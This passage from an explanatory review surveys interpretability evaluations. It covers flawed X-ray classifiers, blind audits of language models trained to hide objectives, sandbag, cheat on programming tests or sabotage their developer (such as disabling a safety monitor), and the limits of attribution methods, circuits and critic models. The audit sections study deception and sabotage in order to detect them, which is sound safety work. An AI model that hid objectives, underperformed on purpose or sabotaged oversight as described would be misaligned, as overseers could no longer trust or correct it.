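| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the group that had the warning and saw TCAV scores rejected the flawed classifier. Without the warning, no explanation led people to reject it.

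The explanations may still have helped people who had no warning. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores rated the flawed classifier one point lower than the normal one, while the control group rated both at 4. A drop to 3 isn't a rejection, but it might be enough to make a hospital re-examine the classifier. However, people who had the warning and saw only predictions rated the flawed classifier a point *higher* than the normal one, for no obvious reason, so one-point differences between medians are weak evidence either way. Influential training images seem to have made people equally lukewarm about every classifier they rated.

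### A classifier in place of the user

Later in 2022, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They replaced the human user with a second network that classified each explanation as coming from a flawed or a sound model. For each spurious signal, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models. They then trained the second network on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each.

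The idea comes from information theory. If half the explanations come from flawed models and half from sound ones, the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach, in bits, is

$$1-D_{\text{JS}}(E_{\text{flawed}},E_{\text{sound}}),$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions of explanations are. It is 0 if they are identical, which leaves the classifier guessing, and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers seldom get close to the lowest loss, so Cardozo and colleagues report plain accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. They used two collections of simple artificial images, and a small square, a stripe or random noise as the signal. The ranges cover the three signals:

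| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The explanations clearly contained information about the flaw, much of it invisible to people. In the three-dimensional collection, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time even for heatmaps of images that did not contain the signal and came from classes unconnected with it.

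The two studies mostly answer different questions. Cardozo and colleagues test whether explanations contain information about the flaw, and Adebayo and colleagues test whether a person can use it. Unlike the people, the classifier was trained on labelled explanations from 70 models with the same flaw it had to detect. It wasn't told what the signal was, but it had many examples to learn from. A hospital that already had 70 copies of its classifier labelled as flawed would have little need for an explanation method. The result would be more impressive if a classifier trained to detect reliance on tags and stripes could also detect reliance on blur.

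Another reason for caution comes from a test by Cardozo and colleagues, who constructed ideal heatmaps for a simple task with a stripe as the signal. The classifier reached only 82% accuracy on them because some images have no stripe and belong to the class not associated with it. A flawed model and a sound one should both use the shape in those images, so their correct heatmaps are identical. Real heatmaps of such images still gave better than chance accuracy in all their experiments, so the classifier was probably picking up some side effect of training rather than the model's use of the signal.

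They do have a good objection to the similarity scores in the earlier study. Heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, against 1.000 for the ideal maps, while their own classifier got 51% from the noise. So a high similarity score can mean very little. The objection doesn't affect the experiment with 200 people, which didn't use those scores.

### Blind audits of language models

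A planted flaw in a language model is usually a behaviour, such as flattering users or favouring one country. Researchers call a model trained to have such a flaw a *model organism*, by analogy with laboratory animals, and call the search for the flaw an *audit*.

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known early audit, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and not to admit it. The objective was to please the automatic grader used in training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. Three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams' tools included sparse autoencoders, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the features these identified with helping to reveal the objective.

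That result was encouraging, but it came from one model and four teams. Auditing a single flawed model also can't show how often the same teams would report a flaw in a sound one. Nobody can repeat the audit with the same teams, because they now know what the flaw is.

Software doesn't have this last problem. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gave the same model to an *agent*, a language model that uses tools to run its own investigation. The agent found the objective in 13% of its runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. To counter this, the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the figure to 42%.

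The scoring in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) is stricter. *Sandbagging* means deliberately underperforming on a test. One team prepared five models, each either a sandbagger or benign, and another team had to tell them apart. To win outright, the investigators had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model, so they couldn't win by accusing every model. They also had to support each accusation with evidence that scored at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to the models' outputs alone was not enough to identify the sandbaggers.

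In January 2026, Anthropic audited five versions of a Claude model (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). It had trained three of them to sabotage the company's work, for example by disabling a safety monitor when asked to repair it, and the other two were benign. An automated agent tested all five in about 2,100 conversations. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to review the results, and classified all five correctly. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

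The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual conversations with the other two contained plain evidence, including statements of intent, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid this evidence. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

Five models are too few to estimate error rates. An auditor who detects only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in 20, and one who accuses 78% of benign models would clear both benign ones about as often. The evidence is more convincing than the count, because a model that writes down its plan to sabotage its developer leaves little room for doubt. But these written plans also made the test easy, and Treutlein and colleagues say they didn't train the models to hide what they were doing.

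### Ten guesses at a hidden behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench so that researchers could compare auditing tools on many models at once. It consists of 56 models based on Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some grow steadily more excitable as a conversation goes on. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations that show it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method. The 56 models cover every combination of behaviour, planting method and method of preventing admissions. Tests confirmed that every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

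The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. It ran 16 times on each model in each configuration and finished every run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess matched.

| Tools | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
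| Chat and varied situations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Chat and varied openings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

In the three best configurations, another language model wrote up to 100 different prompts at a time, ran the target on all of them and returned the results. Without this help, the same three ways of prompting did no better than ordinary chat (34.5% to 35.0%).

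Petri, the tool in which one language model tests another in invented scenarios, helped the agent detect some behaviours but made it worse at detecting others. With Petri's summaries, the agent found in 41 of 64 runs that a model gave in to users who were wrong, up from 17 with chat alone. But it noticed a model's preoccupation with animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Petri's standard scenarios are mostly about opportunities for sabotage, which few of the 14 behaviours involve, so Petri could easily have done better than chat on a different list of behaviours.

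Honesty steering changes a model's internal activity in a direction calculated from the contrast between an honest and a dishonest answer. When it was applied to models with hidden flaws, they often produced confessions to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent spent time on false leads.

These figures provide little information about false alarms. Every model in AuditBench has a planted flaw, and the scoring doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so an agent that ended every run with the same ten popular suspicions would get some credit. If each successful list contains one correct guess, only about 6% of the agent's guesses are right even with the best tool. Some of the other guesses may describe real faults of the original Llama, which the researchers didn't remove. The scores are still useful for comparing tools, because the rules were the same for all of them, but they don't measure how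 far to trust an accusation.

### How an agent can miss good evidence

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, partly by showing each tool's output to a language model that knew the hidden behaviour and asking it whether the output was strong evidence for that behaviour. Several tools that did well on such tests made little difference to the agent's success, a discrepancy the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

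Some of the gap arises because it's much easier to recognise evidence for a known behaviour than to work out an unknown behaviour from the evidence. The saliency maps in the X-ray study had the same weakness. One AuditBench model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint to anyone who knows about the cheating. The agent saw these features but asked general questions about coding and puzzles. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model's growing enthusiasm quite directly, but the agent attributed it to flattery.

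Agents also underuse their tools. An agent that could ask the model to continue a plain text never did so in two thirds of its runs. The automated version of this tool reliably exposed some behaviours that had been planted through documents, but with the manual version the agent found them in only about 15% of runs. Much of the automated version's advantage probably comes from running the continuations that the agent didn't request.

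The opposite problem is relying on a tool too much. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation, that had little to do with the hidden behaviour.

When an agent followed up the evidence, a tool could make a large difference. With chat alone, the agent uncovered one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It did so in 8 runs with features from a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so stronger agents may already close part of the gap. A stronger agent would not fix a tool that produces misleading evidence, as honesty steering did.

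### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A hospital tag is a fairly realistic flaw to plant, since real X-rays contain similar markers, but it is easy to recognize because it obviously has nothing to do with bones. A chest drain is harder to recognize as a flaw. It belongs in an X-ray of a treated patient, so a doctor who sees it highlighted may not suspect a problem.

With language models, the results depend heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder training against admitting it. It was 22.2% for models that had learned the behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training. On this harder group, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. The most successful tool, which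 has the model continue plain texts, succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the document-trained models. Those models had learned from 40,000 documents about their own behaviour, so the tool may have worked largely by getting them to reproduce that training text.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) provides independent evidence that this sort of training leaves traces. It compares the internal activity of 33 models before and after planting. The difference revealed what the extra training had been about, even when the models were reading unrelated text. Ordinary training covers many subjects at once and should leave much fainter traces, so the researchers advise mixing as much unrelated material as possible into the extra training.

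Szablewski and colleagues checked whether such precautions work. They made 61 small models with harmless oddities: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same oddity showed it at similar rates, mostly within six percentage points. Without this adjustment, a behaviour might be easier to find because the model shows it more often.

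Large differences remained between training methods. Models were usually among the hardest to interpret when the researchers altered part of the original training data, so that the model learned the oddity along with everything else at that stage. The oddity was even harder to find when a second model of a different make learned it only from the first model's answers. Activation oracles identified it 16.3% of the time on average in these models, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained ones. Mixing in unrelated material had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the oddity harder to find in two, easier to find in two, and made little difference in four.

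The ranking of training methods also changed from one oddity to another, and sometimes between the two base models. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference in the one case tested, so luck in training probably doesn't explain the results. The models had only about a billion parameters and their oddities were harmless, so the exact figures may not carry over to large models with dangerous behaviours. But a tool's score on models whose oddities were all planted the same way clearly isn't a general measure of the tool.

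Planting a flaw may damage a model in other ways. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) reports that many model organisms, including some from AuditBench, follow instructions less well and have less consistent preferences than the models they came from. Some also recite their training documents. Of 18,584 texts generated by Qwen-based AuditBench models that had been trained on documents, 15.2% mentioned the fictional AI system or company from those documents, often in response to a prompt unrelated to AI.

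An AuditBench researcher replied that the Qwen models were a side project, trained in an unusual format without reasoning, and that the main results came from the Llama models. Another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak, since a model trained to be poetic or flattering will follow precise instructions less well, but agreed that the planted behaviours stand out more than they should in a hard audit. A third group reported exploiting the leaks with a tool that looks for texts to which the planted model assigns a far higher probability than a trusted reference model does. They say the tool raises the average detection rate on AuditBench to 73%. They see this as a problem with the benchmark, because a model that had become deceptive by itself would have no such documents to leak.

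All this suggests that planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones, but artificial training can also make an audit harder. The benign models in Anthropic's audit misbehaved more than the company's released models, which hid two of the three saboteurs from the automated summary. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the agent would have exposed all three if they had been compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The detection rate for planted flaws is therefore not a reliable upper limit on the rate for natural ones. Szablewski and colleagues recommend planting the same behaviour in many different ways, matching how strongly the models show it, and never treating the result for any single model as meaningful.

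## What proofs and repeated analyses show about the limits of explanations

Testing a method on models with planted flaws shows how often it finds the faults in those particular models. A proof can show that a method must fail on some models, however carefully people use it. Repeating an analysis with different but equally defensible settings can show how much the result depends on the analyst's choices.

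### A proof about feature scores

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that when feature scores have two common properties, using them to predict what would happen if a feature changed can be no better than guessing. People often use scores this way. A loan applicant whose income has a positive score, for instance, may conclude that earning more would help.

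The scores are *complete* if they add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over a set of comparison inputs. They are *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. If $\Phi_j(f)$ is the score of feature $j$ in model $f$, $x$ is the input and $X$ is a random comparison input, the two properties are

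$$\sum_j\Phi_j(f)=f(x)-\mathbb E[f(X)],\qquad f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)\;\Rightarrow\;\Phi_j(f)=\Phi(f_j).$$

SHAP and integrated gradients have both.

Suppose two lenders' models use income as their only input. The table below gives each model's approval score at five incomes that are equally common among past applicants.

| Income (thousands) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
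| Model A | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

For an applicant who earns 40, both models output 0.60. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its score to be 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20 in both models. But an income of 50 raises the output to 0.65 in model A and lowers it to 0.05 in model B.

Conversely, a model that matches A from 30 to 50 but outputs 1.00 at 20 and at 60 has an average of 0.66, so income gets a score of −0.06, even though a small raise has the same effect as in A. Because of linearity, adding functions of other features to the model doesn't change the score for income, so the problem also occurs in models with many features.

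The theorem covers any rule for turning scores into an answer about the model's behaviour near $x$, such as whether the output varies with feature $j$ at all. Let $D$ be the rule's detection rate and $A$ its false alarm rate. If the scores are complete and linear, and the models can be any function made of straight pieces, as many ordinary neural networks can, then

$$D\le A.$$

Tossing a coin gives $D=A$. The result is about the worst case. For every model on which the rule is right, there is an equally simple one on which it is wrong. This doesn't establish whether the rule also fails on the networks people train in practice. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks to high accuracy on real data, including measurements of wine and small photographs. They then used SHAP and integrated gradients to judge whether the output was rising or falling, or whether it varied at all.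 The accuracy of these judgments was close to that of guessing.

### Where the theorem stops

The theorem doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear. In that case the SHAP score is the feature's weight times the distance of its value from the average, so anyone who knows the distance can recover the weight, unless the distance is zero. The theorem also doesn't apply to the slope exactly at $x$, which the gradient gives directly. And the scores do account for the difference between the model's output and its average, as completeness requires, so income does account for the applicant scoring 0.20 above the average.

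Questions about nearby inputs are better answered by changing the feature and running the model again, as in the intervention tests. If the model doesn't use the feature, the output stays the same, so there are no false alarms. If a share $q$ of the nearby values would reveal a change, the chance of detecting it is calculated in the same way as for random failure tests. With $q=0.1$, 29 random tries detect the change 95% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a limit on how steeply the output can change guarantees a minimum $q$ for any variation worth detecting. Without such a limit, the tests could miss a sharp spike between the tested values.

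*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a similar failure in much simpler functions, with only one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead of single features. The two credit factors that raised a risk score by 4 only in combination would then get one score of 4 as a pair instead of 2 each. The lender would still have to know which factors belong together.

### Several explanations for the same evidence

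Finding a circuit inside a network involves running the network with parts changed, which should avoid the problem with feature scores, but it can still leave several possible circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network that outputs its input, either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if either part is 1.

Suppose a network contains two parts, A and B, and an analyst looks for the circuit that produces its behaviour by setting everything outside each candidate circuit to 0. A alone reproduces the behaviour, as do B alone and the two together. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the pair but leaves A and B tied. Since swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, no general preference for simple explanations can break the tie.

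In a different experiment, the analyst sets A to 1 while the input is 0, and the network outputs 1. The explanation "B alone" predicts 0, so it is wrong. The same experiment on B rules out "A alone", leaving only the explanation that includes both A and B.

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the available evidence could, in principle, single out its value. To apply this to explanations, the researchers first specify which questions about the model an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. An explanation $e$ then has an average error

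$$L(e)=\mathbb E_q\bigl[D(\text{model's answer to }q,\ e\text{'s answer to }q)\bigr],$$

where $q$ is a random question and $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. The task is identifiable if only one allowed explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that nobody cares about. In the tiny network, three explanations had zero error until the analyst asked more questions.

The researchers separate this problem from others that can look like it:

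- *Estimation error* means that the result changes with the random seed, the sample or the settings, or that the analyst forgot a correction. The chance correlations in an untrained BERT are partly of this kind.
- *Misspecification* means that even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits badly, as when LIME fits a weighted sum to a model whose features interact strongly.
- *Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
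- A *mismatch with the claim* means that the analyst measured something else, for example by showing that a probe can read a concept from a network and reporting that the network uses it.

More data reduces estimation error, but it won't separate A from B if every new example asks the same question.

Non-identifiability has two sources. The first is too little evidence. If every pneumonia patient in a data set came from one hospital and every healthy patient from another, a probe that seems to detect pneumonia in a network may be detecting the hospital. The researchers' remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for example only simple probes, though they add that readers should treat such a restriction as an assumption and not a finding. The second source, present in the tiny network, is that two mechanisms are each sufficient. The remedy there is to run more experiments, which was easy because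 the analyst knew about both parts. In a large network, where a backup may operate only on some inputs, nobody knows in advance which experiments would distinguish the candidate explanations.

### One behaviour, thousands of analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much this could matter to a regulator. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document the "general logic" of high-risk systems. If a company filed a circuit as part of that documentation, a second analyst using the same model and software should reach a compatible conclusion.

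The test used GPT-2 small, an old language model, and a well-known task. Given a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Mahale varied seven choices:

- how to score the connections (seven options)
- what to put in place of the activity removed (seven)
- how to alter the sentences that supply replacement activity (four, where relevant)
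- how to measure the circuit's success (four)
- how strict a threshold the circuit has to meet (three)
- how to word the prompts (two)
- which random sample of prompts to use (five)

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before the main run. One of the scoring methods crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them, and the other 7,561 each produced a claim. A fixed program, not a language model, turned each circuit into a claim about where in the network it mainly lies and how spread out it is.

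If $n_c$ of the $N$ analyses lead to claim $c$, the chance that two different analyses disagree is

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Here $F$ was 73.2%. The most common claim, supported by 41.1% of the analyses, was a widely distributed circuit in the early layers. The next, supported by 28.5%, was a sparse circuit in the late layers. Mahale's loosest standard for filing a claim would require support from 80% of the analyses.

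Part of the disagreement comes from size. Some analyses kept 10 connections and others 10,000, so it is no surprise that they described the circuit differently. Mahale therefore repeated the comparison under stricter conditions:

| Comparison | Pairs that disagree |
| --- | --- |
| All analyses | 73.2% |
| Same measure of success | 59.4% |
| Location only | 57.3% |
| Location only, circuits of the same size | 27.1% |
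| Location only, random circuits of the same size | 38.2% |

The circuits carry some information about location, since they agree more often than random ones. But the overall disagreement rate of 27.1% is lowered by circuits with 5,000 or more connections, which always led to the same claim and make up over a third of the total. At each size from 10 to 2,000 connections, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed.

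These percentages don't measure the chance that two real analysts would disagree. The grid weights every combination equally, while analysts prefer some combinations to others. The threshold also removed combinations unevenly, so one measure of success supplied 52% of the remaining analyses instead of the planned 25%.

The study also covers only one model and one task. Mahale has registered a repeat on another small model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) covered three tasks and three model architectures, and found that resampling the data or changing the settings often produced a substantially different circuit. It doesn't report how often the conclusions drawn from those circuits would have changed.

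### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Two circuits can share few connections and still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports this for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the right answer is D. In each model, the researchers extracted a circuit three times for each of five word groups (rare, common, two in between and a mix), which gave 75 circuits in total.

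The circuits for rare words were larger and looked specialised. But connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between rare and common words also didn't disturb the answer. To check that the tests could detect a real difference, they were also run on small networks trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and they correctly found two mechanisms.

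The circuits in the GPT-2 study got different examples right. Pairs of circuits agreed on whether an example came out right or wrong 60% of the time, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each succeeded. Mahale uses this result to answer the objection that Mahale's analysts might only be describing one mechanism in different words.

This shows that the circuits aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't show that they are all reasonable accounts of the model. About a third of them had only 10 connections, and circuits that small got only about half the examples right. An analyst who required a circuit to work well would reject many of these and might find fewer contradictions. Some contradictions would probably remain, because more than half of the pairs still disagreed at 1,000 and 2,000 connections.

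The two studies also conflict less than they seem to, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the discovery method fixed, while Mahale changed the method. One method may repeatedly find versions of the same mechanism while different methods identify different parts of the network.

Agreement among the analyses wouldn't have settled the matter either. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, argue that several explanation methods can give the same wrong answer, so each method must first give consistent results on closely related cases. The loan models show why agreement can be weak evidence, since completeness requires every complete method to give income +0.20 in both.

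### Telling equally accurate models apart

The comparisons so far have been between explanations of a single model. A lender may instead have several models that predict about equally well, called a *Rashomon set*, and want to know whether one of them relies on race. The lender can't tell from accuracy, so an explanation would be useful if it differed when the models did.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, point out that common ways of scoring explanations discourage explanations that distinguish between models. Six popular measures compare an explanation with a reference answer, which for a linear model is its list of weights, but they use only the order and signs of the scores. If one model has weights 0.7 and 0.3 and another has 0.5 and 0.3, the same explanation gets a perfect score for both, although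 the first feature matters less in the second model.

An alternative, AXE, checks whether the features listed in an explanation can predict the model's output. Suppose an explanation gives income as the main reason for a decision about an applicant. AXE finds the past applicants with the closest incomes and predicts that the model made the same decision for this applicant as for most of them. The explanation method's score is the share of these predictions that are correct.

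A model's attributions can be altered while its predictions stay the same. Rawal and colleagues used models altered in this way, which decided by sex or race while SHAP or LIME attributed their decisions to a harmless feature. In all ten tests on lending and criminal justice data, the measure AXE scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones. Two older measures, which are based on how the output responds to artificial changes in a feature, failed to do so in three and seven of the tests, respectively.

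AXE's perfect record comes from fairly easy cases, in which each model used a single feature and each explanation named one. The correct feature scored at least 0.95, and the misleading ones at most 0.77. If a harmless-looking feature, such as a postcode, matched race almost perfectly, it would predict the model's decisions almost as well as race does, and the gap between their scores would nearly vanish. AXE also uses only the model's outputs on real data, so it can't separate two models that give the same output for every person in the data. It can help distinguish models that are equally accurate but make different mistakes. The tests covered only tables of data, not images or text.

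Equally good models can have opposite explanations. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines features so closely correlated that a model can rely on either. In one experiment, two features had equal effects on the outcome, and their order of importance flipped about half the time at every level of correlation tested. SHAP correctly calculates each model's scores, so the flips are not calculation errors. If a hospital retrains its classifier and the top two features swap places, the swap alone is not evidence that anything about the disease has changed. The ranking becomes stable only if one feature has a sufficiently larger effect than the other.

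### Explanations as answers to particular questions

One reply to these results is that nobody needs a unique explanation. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) treats an explanation as a statistic, which reduces a complicated function to a few numbers that help answer a question. Economists find average income useful even though it doesn't show what each person earns. Schuster and Boge draw on a similar philosophical view, that an explanation answers a question asked in a particular context.

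The reply works well for the loan applicant. The +0.20 explains why the applicant's score is above average, and the mistake was to use it to judge whether a raise would help, which is a different question.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely accepts this view and holds that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose. It adds that an explanation that looks useful still needs comparison with a null model and an estimate of its uncertainty. It also argues that asking fewer questions can't make an explanation unique, because dropping a question never reduces the number of explanations that fit.

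Whether the ambiguity matters depends on the use. Someone who wants a smaller program that behaves like the tiny network can keep either A or B. But an engineer who wants to stop the behaviour, and has read that A is the circuit, will switch off A, and the network will still produce the behaviour using B.

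## How accurate critiques written by language models are

A *critic model* is a language model that developers have trained or prompted to write down what seems wrong with a piece of work, such as a long program or a scientific paper. It can critique in minutes what an expert might need hours to check. Its critiques are hard to judge just by reading them, because a paragraph about a security flaw can sound equally expert whether or not the flaw exists. Evaluating a critic therefore requires measuring its detection rate and false alarm rate.

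### Noticing a flaw and stating it

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. The models learned to imitate paid labellers, who wrote summaries, marked whether a summary had a flaw, wrote critiques, and marked whether a critique was helpful. In one example, a story about a king ends by identifying him as "Minecraft Steve". The summary gave the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique corrected this to a video game.

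They then compared three abilities by their effect on the quality of the final answer:

- *Generating*: the model writes one answer.
- *Discriminating*: the model writes two answers and scores each for how likely it is to contain a flaw. The experimenters keep the one that looks less likely to be flawed.
- *Critiquing*: the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person checks the critiques, and the experimenters keep the answer with the less serious valid criticism.

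Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right. At least one of two independent answers is then right $1-0.4^2=84\%$ of the time, so a perfect choice between them would be right that often. If choosing by the model's own scores gives a right answer 78% of the time and choosing by its critiques does so only 70% of the time, the scores contain information that the critiques leave out.

This gap matters because a person can check a specific critique, such as that the setting is a video game, against the story, but with only a score of "probably flawed" has to trust the model or start from nothing. If developers train a model on the ratings of people who rely on critiques, the training may also reward answers with flaws that the model can detect but its critiques never mention.

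Saunders and colleagues found that models were better at discriminating than at critiquing on summaries and a logic puzzle, but better at critiquing on six-digit addition and multiple-choice reading questions. Larger models wrote better critiques of summaries, but the gap between discriminating and critiquing stayed about the same size.

The comparison between the critic and the discriminator isn't quite even. The critic can guess wildly with little penalty because someone checks its guesses, while no one checks the discriminator's. On the other hand, the discriminator may pick up on things that aren't worth stating in a critique. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise the style of a labeller whose summaries often have flaws, without detecting any particular flaw.

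The critiques were still useful. With the model's critiques, labellers found 45% of the flaws that colleagues had deliberately hidden in summaries, compared with 27% without them. The share of the labellers' criticisms that were valid hardly changed (71% against 73%).

More recent models also leave out of their answers some flaws that they identified in their reasoning. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 3,146 flawed questions, most of them with images, without asking the models to look for flaws. One question asked for the name of a structure in the skull, but the picture was a geometric diagram. On average, the models objected to 33.2% of the questions, with a range from 14.9% to 60.0%. Five of the models also showed their reasoning, which identified the flaw in 47% of cases, while their answers did so in 28%. On average, 46% of the flaws that appeared in the reasoning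 were missing from the answer.

Li and colleagues attribute this to models putting compliance first. That is plausible, but they measured only whether models objected, not why. They also count a model that silently corrects the question as having missed the flaw. Every question was flawed, so they could not measure a false alarm rate, and without one we can't tell whether the models that objected most were better at noticing flaws or just readier to object.

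### How OpenAI trained a critic of code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic on a harder task, finding bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. They called it CriticGPT and based it on GPT-4. The procedure had five steps:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
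2. The contractors compared critiques of the altered code. They rated each from 1 to 7 for completeness, for whether it caught the recorded bug, for invented bugs and trivial complaints, and for overall helpfulness.
3. A *reward model* learned to predict the overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the critic so that its critiques scored well with the reward model.
5. When the finished critic reviews a program, a search produces 28 candidate critiques and picks one.

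The search picks the critique with the highest value of

$$r+\lambda h,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ sets how much length counts. Suppose a critique with two comments has $r=2.0$ and one with five comments has $r=1.4$. With $\lambda=0.1$ the short one wins, 2.2 to 1.9. With $\lambda=0.3$ the long one wins, 2.9 to 2.6. Longer critiques catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones, so $\lambda$ has much the same role as the threshold of a classifier.

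The inserted bugs made the ratings more reliable, because a contractor who knows where a bug is can easily tell whether a critique has caught it. Contractors agreed less about critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on ratings of those critiques did much worse.

For ChatGPT's own errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more inserted bugs than the paid reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the software libraries. The researchers accept that some people could probably do better than the models.

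The 63% figure measures how often contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques, not how often CriticGPT detected errors, and a contractor may prefer a critique for its style. People had already caught the natural errors, so these errors can't show how well CriticGPT finds ones that people overlook.

Another experiment ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. The figure was 6% when a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique. CriticGPT's flags therefore pointed to worse answers, although the critiques may have swayed some reviewers.

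CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. When contractors edited its critiques, the results were about as complete as the originals and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques people wrote alone. The contractors often deleted comments but less often added any, so they mainly removed false alarms.

### Reviewers that reject correct designs

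The programs in CriticGPT's main tests all had a known bug, so those tests couldn't measure how many correct programs it would reject. That number now matters in practice because companies, including OpenAI, use language models to review code every day.

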